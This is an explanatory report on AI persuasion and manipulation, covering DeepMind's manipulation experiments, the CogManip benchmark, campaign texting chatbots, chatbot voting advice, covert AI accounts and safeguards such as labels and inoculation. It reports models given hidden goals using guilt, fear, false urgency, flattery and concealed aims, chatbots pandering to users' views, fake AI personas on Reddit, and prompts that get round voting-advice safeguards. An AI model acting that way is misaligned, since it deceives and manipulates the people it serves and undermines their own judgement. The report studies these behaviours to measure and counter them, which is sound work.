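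The arguments from the owners' chatbot would be just as good if an independent economist made them. But the resident may have checked them less carefully because she thought the chatbot was neutral. The owners have deceived her about their purpose, even if everything they told her about the stadium was fair. The nagging teenager, however, hides nothing, so not all manipulation depends on a hidden aim.

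### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can harm someone. Manipulation harms a person through the process itself because it doesn't respect her ability to decide for herself, even if the attempt fails or leaves her with a true belief. Persuasion can also harm her through its outcome, if the resulting belief or action is bad for her.

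Suppose a chatbot invents city bankruptcies to frighten the neighbour out of his belief that stadiums create jobs. He ends up with the right answer, but the chatbot has wronged him. Honest persuasion can also end badly. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone gives a parent good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal, but neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

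Many philosophers think that manipulation is wrong in itself but that a good enough purpose can sometimes justify it. Real conversations tend to mix manipulation with rational persuasion. A fitness coach might cite solid research on exercise and then make a client feel ashamed of her body.

The EU's AI law defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but developers have a practical reason to look at the process. They can examine what a model writes before they release it, while the effects on users may not appear until months later.

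### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the ordinary notion of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a choice is someone's own if it began with their will and manipulated if it began with somebody else's. If Bob lies about what a button does and another person presses it, people trace the act back to Bob.

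But a person's will has causes too, such as hunger, upbringing and past conversations. The better an observer understands these causes, the harder it is to find a choice that began with the person alone. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers several replacements for the ordinary notion of manipulation. An AI could avoid changing what people want, but true information often does that too. It could guide people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but he does not know how to train an AI to do this, and reflection might not lead to a single answer. It could also have no preference about what its listeners end up believing, but a good teacher cares whether her students understand.

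In the comments, one reader argues that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists, because any intelligent system that divides a problem among its parts must somehow stop those parts from overwriting one another's goals. Byrnes replies that human brains are not made of such separate parts.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with an advanced AI that could change people's desires. His objection is hard to answer in that case but weaker for factual beliefs, because although all beliefs have causes, only some of those causes depend on the truth. If the neighbour changes his mind because of honest job figures from comparable cities, he would have kept his view had those cities gained jobs. A chatbot that invents its figures can produce the same ones whether or not those cities gained jobs. This difference does not depend on free will, but it can't settle how much a city should value having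 a team.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated a proposal, in the finance experiments they divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements.

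The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Goal and tactics:** the AI had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Goal only:** the AI had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Information cards:** participants turned over cards that favoured one side and did not talk with an AI.

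People in the first two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the AI. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a campaign group. In finance, they could invest an extra bonus in their chosen strategy, and in health, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, but participants learned this only afterwards.

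The researchers measured belief change in two ways. Participants who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the middle of the scale. The others counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Information cards | AI, goal only | AI, goal and tactics |
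|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

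The AI had its largest advantage over the cards in finance, the only subject in which it reliably affected what people did with their money. In the policy experiments, both versions of the AI changed more opinions than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition (39% and 40%, against 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the AI given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

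The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make the effects sound larger. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking with the manipulative AI and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the card group. The odds ratio is (316/328) / (99/489), or 4.76, but people who talked with the manipulative AI were only about three times as likely to strengthen their view as those in the card group.

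*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary, describes the AI as least effective on health. This is partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive, with what looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. People were slightly more likely to change sides on health than on policy after talking with the manipulative AI, so its small advantage over the cards on health does not mean that people resisted it. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

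The cards are a demanding comparison because they were persuasive messages themselves. But the experiments can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation, because no participant talked with a neutral AI.

Indian participants' results differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in only 5 of 12. These counts come from the paper's detailed results, and its text gives slightly different totals. In policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign up for something or commit money.

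Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test for manipulation wherever people will use a model. That is sensible, but their comparisons between countries combined people who had talked with the AI and people who had only read cards. The results show that the populations responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not necessarily that the AI had more influence in one country than another.

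### Why more tactics did not mean more success

For the policy conversations, the researchers also measured the AI's propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative tactics. Another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and maligning a group of people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the AI given only a goal.

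The first version therefore used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies, but it persuaded 49% of opponents to change sides, compared with 46% for the other version. The margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the tactics may have helped a little, but they did not triple the effect.

Both versions argued for one side, and those arguments may account for most of the persuasion, in which case adding guilt or fear would make little difference. Some tactics may also have put people off. Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant. A simple count of tactics lumps them all together, so any that help and any that backfire could cancel out.

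These links are only correlations. For example, an AI might appeal to guilt because it is already losing the argument. Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made, and they corrected results from an earlier version of the paper after finding a data error.

Tactics are also hard to count. The model that checked the replies was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate when measured against human raters on a set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of those harder replies, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would produce, and even less with ordinary raters. Such errors would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker than it is.

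Instructions to manipulate did matter in some of the other experiments. On health, 55% of people changed sides after talking with the AI told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the AI given only a goal. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear what caused the difference. Manipulation can evidently succeed, but the number of tactics doesn't reliably predict when it will.

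### Tests without human listeners

This is a problem for tests that measure only what a model writes. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, shopping, life decisions, social controversies and situations with unclear rules. Each model had a hidden objective and talked for four turns with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o with an invented personality and weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

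Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150 for manipulation. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being similarly capable, which suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. None of the 13 models flatly denied an established fact. They more often flattered the user or hid their aims.

GPT-4o also rated how well the simulated user had resisted, and this rating had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score. That seems to contradict DeepMind's results, but the test did not measure whether real people changed their minds. GPT-4o played the user and judged both the manipulation and the resistance, so it may have rated resistance lower because it had detected a lot of manipulation. Even in this test, the more common strategies were not always the more successful ones, as tactical deception was among the most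 common but had no reliable link with resistance.

Simulated users can also change how a model behaves. In DeepMind's simulated policy conversations, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it was given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because real and simulated people behave differently, but the researchers could also push the model harder when no real people were involved. When they told the AI just to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

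Tests like *CogManip* are still useful for finding harm in the process. They are cheap, put nobody at risk and can run before a model's release. If a model exploits a simulated user's loneliness, its developer has something to fix whether or not real people would fall for it. But a high score does not show that a model would change more minds than one with a low score. To measure that, developers need experiments with people, which DeepMind now uses to help judge whether its models have reached a safety threshold for manipulation. King warns, however, that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

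### Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracies

The strongest case for benign AI persuasion comes from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had a chatbot try to talk them out of it. The chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, had information on how strongly each person believed the theory and responded to that person's reasons. The researchers instructed it in a single paragraph to persuade people effectively in simple language and encourage them to reflect. After the conversations, participants believed the theories less. Later experiments suggest that this was rational persuasion. The conversations worked just as well when people thought the chatbot was a human expert, and chatbots promoting conspiracies became much less persuasive when they were barred from making false claims.

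Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most research in this field measures only short-term changes in attitude. They want researchers to study what people do afterwards, whether their new beliefs last and whether they change how they look for information. Someone might abandon one conspiracy theory and soon find another on the same website. A lower belief score also does not show whether a person weighed the evidence or deferred to the AI, a difference that separates rational persuasion from some kinds of manipulation.

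Wardle and colleagues also examined the DebunkBot transcripts and found reactions that the average result doesn't show. Some people thought the chatbot was gullible because it trusted official sources, and others thought liberals had programmed it. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Like many of the students in the moral dumbfounding interviews, this person had run out of replies without being convinced. Such conversations might have strengthened some people's beliefs, although the transcripts can't establish this and the evidence that corrections backfire is mixed.

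The chatbot often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised their views without being told to. These techniques come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, so good facts may not fully explain the chatbot's effect. But in the British political experiments, the prompt to draw out the listener's views first was the least persuasive of the eight, so a good listening style is unlikely to be enough without good facts.

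These objections show what the studies haven't yet measured, but they don't make the conversations manipulative. A chatbot that answers a person's own reasons with accurate evidence is about as close to rational persuasion as any in this research. It would be closer still if it told people its goal at the start.

### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, thinks the main reason to worry about persuasive AI is that a few powerful organisations could gain too much influence over public debate. They could come to dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. This could happen even if every conversation were honest and AI were no more persuasive than people are.

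Suppose there are ten good arguments for building a stadium and ten against. Campaigners, economists and residents would normally raise most of them. If people instead ask a few popular chatbots, which usually give eight arguments for and two against, the public debate becomes lopsided even though each argument is sound. The mayor did something similar when he chose which facts to tell one voter, but a chatbot company could do it to everyone at once, perhaps without meaning to.

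The danger depends on how many independent suppliers there are. Campaigns and community groups don't have to rely on the largest companies, since even a small open model can be highly persuasive. But more suppliers do not guarantee more variety. In the study of AI-edited social media posts, models from different companies shifted opinions in largely similar directions.

Tests of single conversations can't detect this problem. Researchers would have to collect the arguments that chatbots give many people on the same question and compare them with the arguments available elsewhere. Neither DeepMind's experiments nor *CogManip* did this.

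## How AI persuasion reaches voters outside experiments

Voters encounter AI persuasion in three main ways. Campaigns use chatbots to text them, voters ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice, and propagandists post AI-written text from fake accounts. In the 2026 US midterms, far more people asked a general chatbot about the election than talked with any one campaign's chatbot.

### Campaigns that text voters

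A campaign chatbot starts by texting a voter, who can reply, ignore the message or opt out. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how the company Convos.ai runs such conversations. The chatbot discusses only the speeches, press releases and other material the campaign supplies. It scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so staff know whom to contact again.

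Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations.

Vector trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, the listening technique that was the least persuasive of the eight strategies in the British experiments. But conversations in those experiments lasted ten turns at most, while Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of people who reply to its chatbot stay for at least an hour. One woman texted for more than half an hour before she described coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone.

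Santalucia says the chatbot can then relate such experiences to the candidate or cause it represents. If so, it connects what a voter feels to how she should vote, much as a writing assistant supplies words for an opinion. The only evidence for this is the firm's own account, and CBS News does not report a controlled test of whether these conversations change votes.

### How many votes 35,000 conversations might change

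Vector sent 3,000,000 texts, and about 35,000 of them (1.2%) led to a conversation. In the American election experiment, about 1 in 25 people switched their stated vote to the chatbot's candidate. At that rate, Vector's conversations would have changed about 1,400 stated votes. This estimate depends on several assumptions, most of which make it too high.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | Likely error in the estimate |
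|---|---|---|
| Each conversation involved a different person | Some voters may have had several | Too high |
| Nobody who replied already supported the candidate | Supporters may be the keenest to reply, and they cannot switch | Too high |
| Every conversation was a full attempt to persuade | Some only gathered opinions or ended quickly, but others lasted an hour | Probably too high |
| Voters respond like paid participants | Voters may be warier of a chatbot that says it works for a campaign | Probably too high |
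| The chatbot caused every switch | The American experiment had no neutral control group | Too high |
| People vote as they said they would | Much of the effect fades within a month | Too high |
| Other races are as hard to shift as Trump against Harris | Voters know less about most candidates | Too low |
| Only switched votes matter | A chatbot may also get supporters to vote or donate | Too low |

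The second assumption matters because the 1 in 25 had moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting him or her, as Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) explain in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*. If half of Vector's 35,000 were already supporters, only 17,500 could switch, and about 700 would. If a third of those switches lasted until election day, about 230 would remain. At the Canadian and Polish rate of 1 in 10, however, the full 35,000 conversations would produce 3,500 switches.

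The rate also differed between the two American chatbots. According to Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*, the pro-Harris chatbot converted 1 in 21 people and the pro-Trump chatbot 1 in 35. Instead of 1,400 votes, that would mean about 1,700 at the Harris chatbot's rate or 1,000 at the Trump chatbot's.

The total, whatever it is, is spread across all the campaigns that hired the firm. For Parsi's 400 conversations, a rate of 1 in 25 gives 16 votes. That could decide a very close local race but would rarely matter in a congressional race.

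### How many people ask a chatbot about an election

General chatbots can reach voters without texting them, because voters start the conversations. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October. Eight percent were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote. That is about 3% of all adults, or more than 8 million people.

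Other surveys found much wider use. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information.

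Differences in the questions probably explain much of this. Pew asked about chatbots, while the other two asked about AI more broadly, and AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use it. Some respondents may have included the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025) found that 65% of adults saw these at least sometimes. A voter who reads one while looking up a candidate may not think of that as using a chatbot.

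A Yale study from October 2026 recruited about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races, all of whom already used chatbots at least once a week. They talked about the election with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. That figure is better compared with Pew's 40% than with its 8%, because the 36% and the 40% both describe people who were already using a chatbot to learn about the election.

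Companies' own data suggest that such conversations are a small share of chatbot use. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Most of those users asked where candidates stood on particular issues rather than whom to vote for.

### When chatbots recommend a candidate

Most companies don't want their chatbots to tell people how to vote, and the chatbots usually refuse at first. In the Yale study, when people asked for a recommendation without describing their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After people shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

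Princeton researchers got a very different result for ChatGPT, which recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked it prepared questions through their own accounts just before the vote. In one request for advice, users said the cost of living was their main concern and asked which candidate to choose for the Senate in Texas.

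The Princeton questions named one priority and allowed no follow-up, whereas the Yale participants could explain their views over several messages. The two teams may also have counted recommendations differently, since a chatbot can say that a candidate is the closest match without telling the user to vote for her. Follow-up questions clearly affect the answers. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as voters, and five chatbots refused them at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four of the five named candidates who matched the invented voter's politics.

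The refusals also weakened after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) repeated the Princeton test with 167 people about a week later, asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. It named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. The researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the past-tense wording caused the change. Either way, the earlier caution seems to have come from a rule about upcoming votes rather than an inability to choose.

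Without that caution, models can strongly favour opposite parties. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which researchers demanded one name in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. The researchers used developer interfaces, and the ordinary apps declined the same question. But Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts could get round the apps' safeguards and that the resulting choices were largely the same.

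### Whether the advice changes anyone's vote

None of these tests measured votes, and some evidence suggests that chatbots' advice often confirms what people already believe. In the first Princeton study, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations moved its answers slightly towards the user's party. On a seven-point scale of partisan slant, answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's side 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. *AI Pandering*, a study with invented users, found that chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

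A chatbot could affect an election by giving voters reasons for preferences they already have. After talking to one, a voter who leans towards a candidate but couldn't say why may be able to explain her choice, and be more willing to vote or to argue with her friends. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that people may leave such conversations more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

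People may also be impressed by advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking with an AI, talking with another person or getting no advice. Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The advisers were not trying to get a particular outcome, so this result does not contradict the petition study, in which chatbots with a goal greatly increased signing.

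Chatbot advice probably matters most in races where voters don't already lean toward a candidate. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for local contests with little news coverage. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for a transit board has few objections to what a chatbot says and may not be able to check it.

### Candidates who try to shape the answers

A candidate can influence the advice chatbots give voters by changing what the chatbots find online. NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

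Some of this helps voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots had no information about the contest. He arranged for himself and his opponents to have profiles on Ballotpedia, an election information website. This was a sensible choice, since ChatGPT cited Ballotpedia in 38% of its answers in the Princeton test before the election.

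The same methods can give one side an advantage. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that in Georgia's Senate race, Jon Ossoff got more chatbot citations than his opponent, Mike Collins, because Ossoff's issue pages were clear and well annotated. Each citation may be accurate, but a voter who asks for a neutral comparison could get a fuller case for the candidate with the better website.

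The sources available to a chatbot can affect which party it recommends. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment, run during Japan's February 2026 election, in which five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to users with left-leaning positions. The researchers attributed the results to which sources the models could access. A party could therefore benefit without planning to influence chatbots if its rivals' material is harder for them to read.

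### Undisclosed AI accounts

Campaign chatbots often identify themselves, but covert accounts pose as ordinary people. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested such accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum's users. The accounts' made-up identities included a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

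For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the user's age, gender and politics from past posts. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that tailored comments did only slightly better than untailored ones. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after widespread protests the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

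The comparison with humans is weak because nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI. Ordinary users also write short replies and jokes, which lower the human average. Everyone who posted had invited counterarguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people who argue about politics online. The false identities may also have made the AI more persuasive, since Nahar and colleagues found that readers were more forgiving of bad arguments when they thought a human had written them.

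Covert political campaigns have had trouble finding an audience. In August 2024, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the US election. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the low end of the second-lowest of six categories. The operation had posted on several platforms, but there was no evidence that real people had widely shared its material.

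Anthropic described a more patient operation in April 2025. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Likes and replies do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Companies can also report only the operations they catch, which may be the clumsier ones.

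The creators of a false story can reach more people, even without followers of their own, if a popular chatbot repeats it before fact-checkers debunk it. Shortly before the midterms, a video that had probably been altered with AI appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP reports that the story had features typical of a Russian disinformation campaign. When the monitoring group NewsGuard asked Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about it, all three repeated the claim. AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, and the tools cited the corrections.

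### Whether limited attention will keep the effect small

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave several reasons to think people are hard to manipulate. Humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them, so there should be few easy ways for a stranger to change what someone does. Attempts to control minds, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, which would be surprising if brief messages could easily convert people.

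These arguments mostly concern brief contact with people the listener has no reason to trust. Barnes thought that friends and partners influence people's views much more, and that persuaders are held back by how few personal conversations they have time for. AI could remove that limit even if it never became more persuasive than a charismatic person. Barnes imagined two ways this might happen:

- **A companion:** over several months, someone becomes attached to a chatbot, which then influences her opinions about as much as an opinionated partner would.
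- **An assistant:** a chatbot is reliable about everything the user can check, so she also trusts it on questions she can't check and lets it filter her news.

Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called the numbers "very made-up". Barnes gave a 15% chance to a much stronger persuader, one that about half of people would trust over all other sources after talking with it. The assistant is more relevant to elections. If a chatbot has always been right about bus times and recipes, the stadium voter may also believe what it says about the city's budget.

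Others expect AI to become so persuasive that people's natural defences will matter less. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it reached superhuman general intelligence, a forecast that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites. Experiments since 2021 show larger effects from short conversations than Barnes's canvassing evidence would suggest, at least on subjects people know little about.

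Making chatbots more persuasive will not by itself make people listen to them, and voters' attention is likely to remain the main limit for campaigns and covert accounts. Cheap AI lets a campaign offer almost unlimited conversation, but voters have no more time for it than before, and someone who gets texts from ten campaigns may ignore them all. Nearly 99% of Vector's texts led to no conversation, and replies could become rarer as the novelty wears off.

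General assistants already have that attention. If they moved 1 in 100 of the 8 million Americans who wanted voting suggestions towards the same party, that would be 80,000 people, nearly 60 times the estimate for Vector. The 2026 tests did not show a uniform push of this kind. ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards each user's own side, and Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties. Whether such a push could happen depends more on the choices of the few companies whose chatbots people already trust than on how many messages anyone can send.

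## What helps people resist: warnings, training and opposing arguments

Labelling a chatbot as an AI does little to reduce its influence on political opinions, but telling people it has instructions to persuade them can cut that influence by about half. Training and live warnings can also make people harder to persuade. It is less clear whether these safeguards help people spot the flaws in bad arguments or just make them more doubtful of all arguments.

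### Better judgement or more suspicion

In a made-up example, a voter reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones about stadiums. The table shows what she believes before any training, after a course that makes her more suspicious, and after a course that improves her judgement.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Judged correctly, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 130 |
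| More suspicious | 54 | 25 | 129 |
| Better judgement | 70 | 25 | 145 |

Both courses reduce the number of false claims she believes from 40 to 25, so they would look equally good in an experiment that used only false claims. But the first course also reduces the number of true claims she believes by 16, and overall she judges claims no better than before.

Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, from response bias, a general shift towards believing or doubting everything. They measure discrimination as d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The voter's d′ is 0.78 before training, 0.77 if she becomes more suspicious and 1.20 if her judgement improves. Persuasion experiments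 rarely ask people to sort true claims from false ones, but researchers can run a similar check by testing a safeguard on an honest chatbot as well as a manipulative one.

### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points, although more than nine in ten readers believed the label.

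Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the earlier British experiments to argue for one of 60 policies. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it identified the content as AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. About 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

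Labels have more effect where people might otherwise be fooled. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A label gives people more reason to doubt an image than an argument, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

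But labels can also discredit accurate information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Readers assumed that the AI had worked without human supervision. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with public health messages, people who knew from the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. If the AI's role was hidden and people found out afterwards, they trusted the source much less.

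### Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, half as far as the others. People in this group wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so they did not resist by leaving early.

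They also reported arguing against the chatbot more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the disclosure helped some people form their own objections. But the researchers asked about this only after people had given their final opinions, and someone who resisted for another reason might also remember objecting.

A vaguer warning may work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read that language models can make mistakes, be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and present information selectively. Such warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

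The 48% figure depends partly on how the researchers combined their results. When the reductions are averaged in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the topics differently, but it makes "about half" less certain than the range suggests.

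People's trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. That is reassuring, but it does not show that the warning improved their judgement. In both sets of experiments, every chatbot was trying to persuade and none gave a balanced answer, so suspicion was always justified. Some of the claims people resisted were probably true. If the neighbour in the stadium example had read such a warning before he saw the accurate job figures, he might have kept his mistaken view.

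Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, where the biased words became part of people's own sentences. A warning may work better when people have a separate speaker to argue with.

### Training people to recognise manipulation

Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, prepares people for manipulation before they meet it. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to a weakened form of manipulation, such as a harmless example of a misleading technique, and explains how the technique works. In the online game *Bad News*, players create and spread joke misinformation on an imitation social network.

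Researchers disagree about whether psychological inoculation improves judgement. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies in which it only made people more sceptical of all news. Proponents of inoculation then re-analysed 33 of their own experiments, with 37,025 participants, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from misinformation without making them more sceptical of all news.

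*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a separate review of 42 studies, also supports the more hopeful view. Training lowered how credible people found misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised how credible they found accurate information by 0.20. General suspicion would have lowered both. However, the training did not reliably make people less willing to share misinformation.

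Results vary with the training and the material. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one kind of training slightly improved people's judgement of false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but not of true statements or of false ones on the other side. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that more familiar measures, including fact-checks and media literacy tips, reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism. Some of the scepticism in such experiments may be artificial. The American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* points out that people can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. It adds that few tests have taken place outside the laboratory.

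The effects also fade. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested people straight after training, just over a week later and about a month later. The table shows the benefit over a control group in standard deviations.

| Training | Same day | 8 or 9 days | 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about misinformation on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
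| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect |

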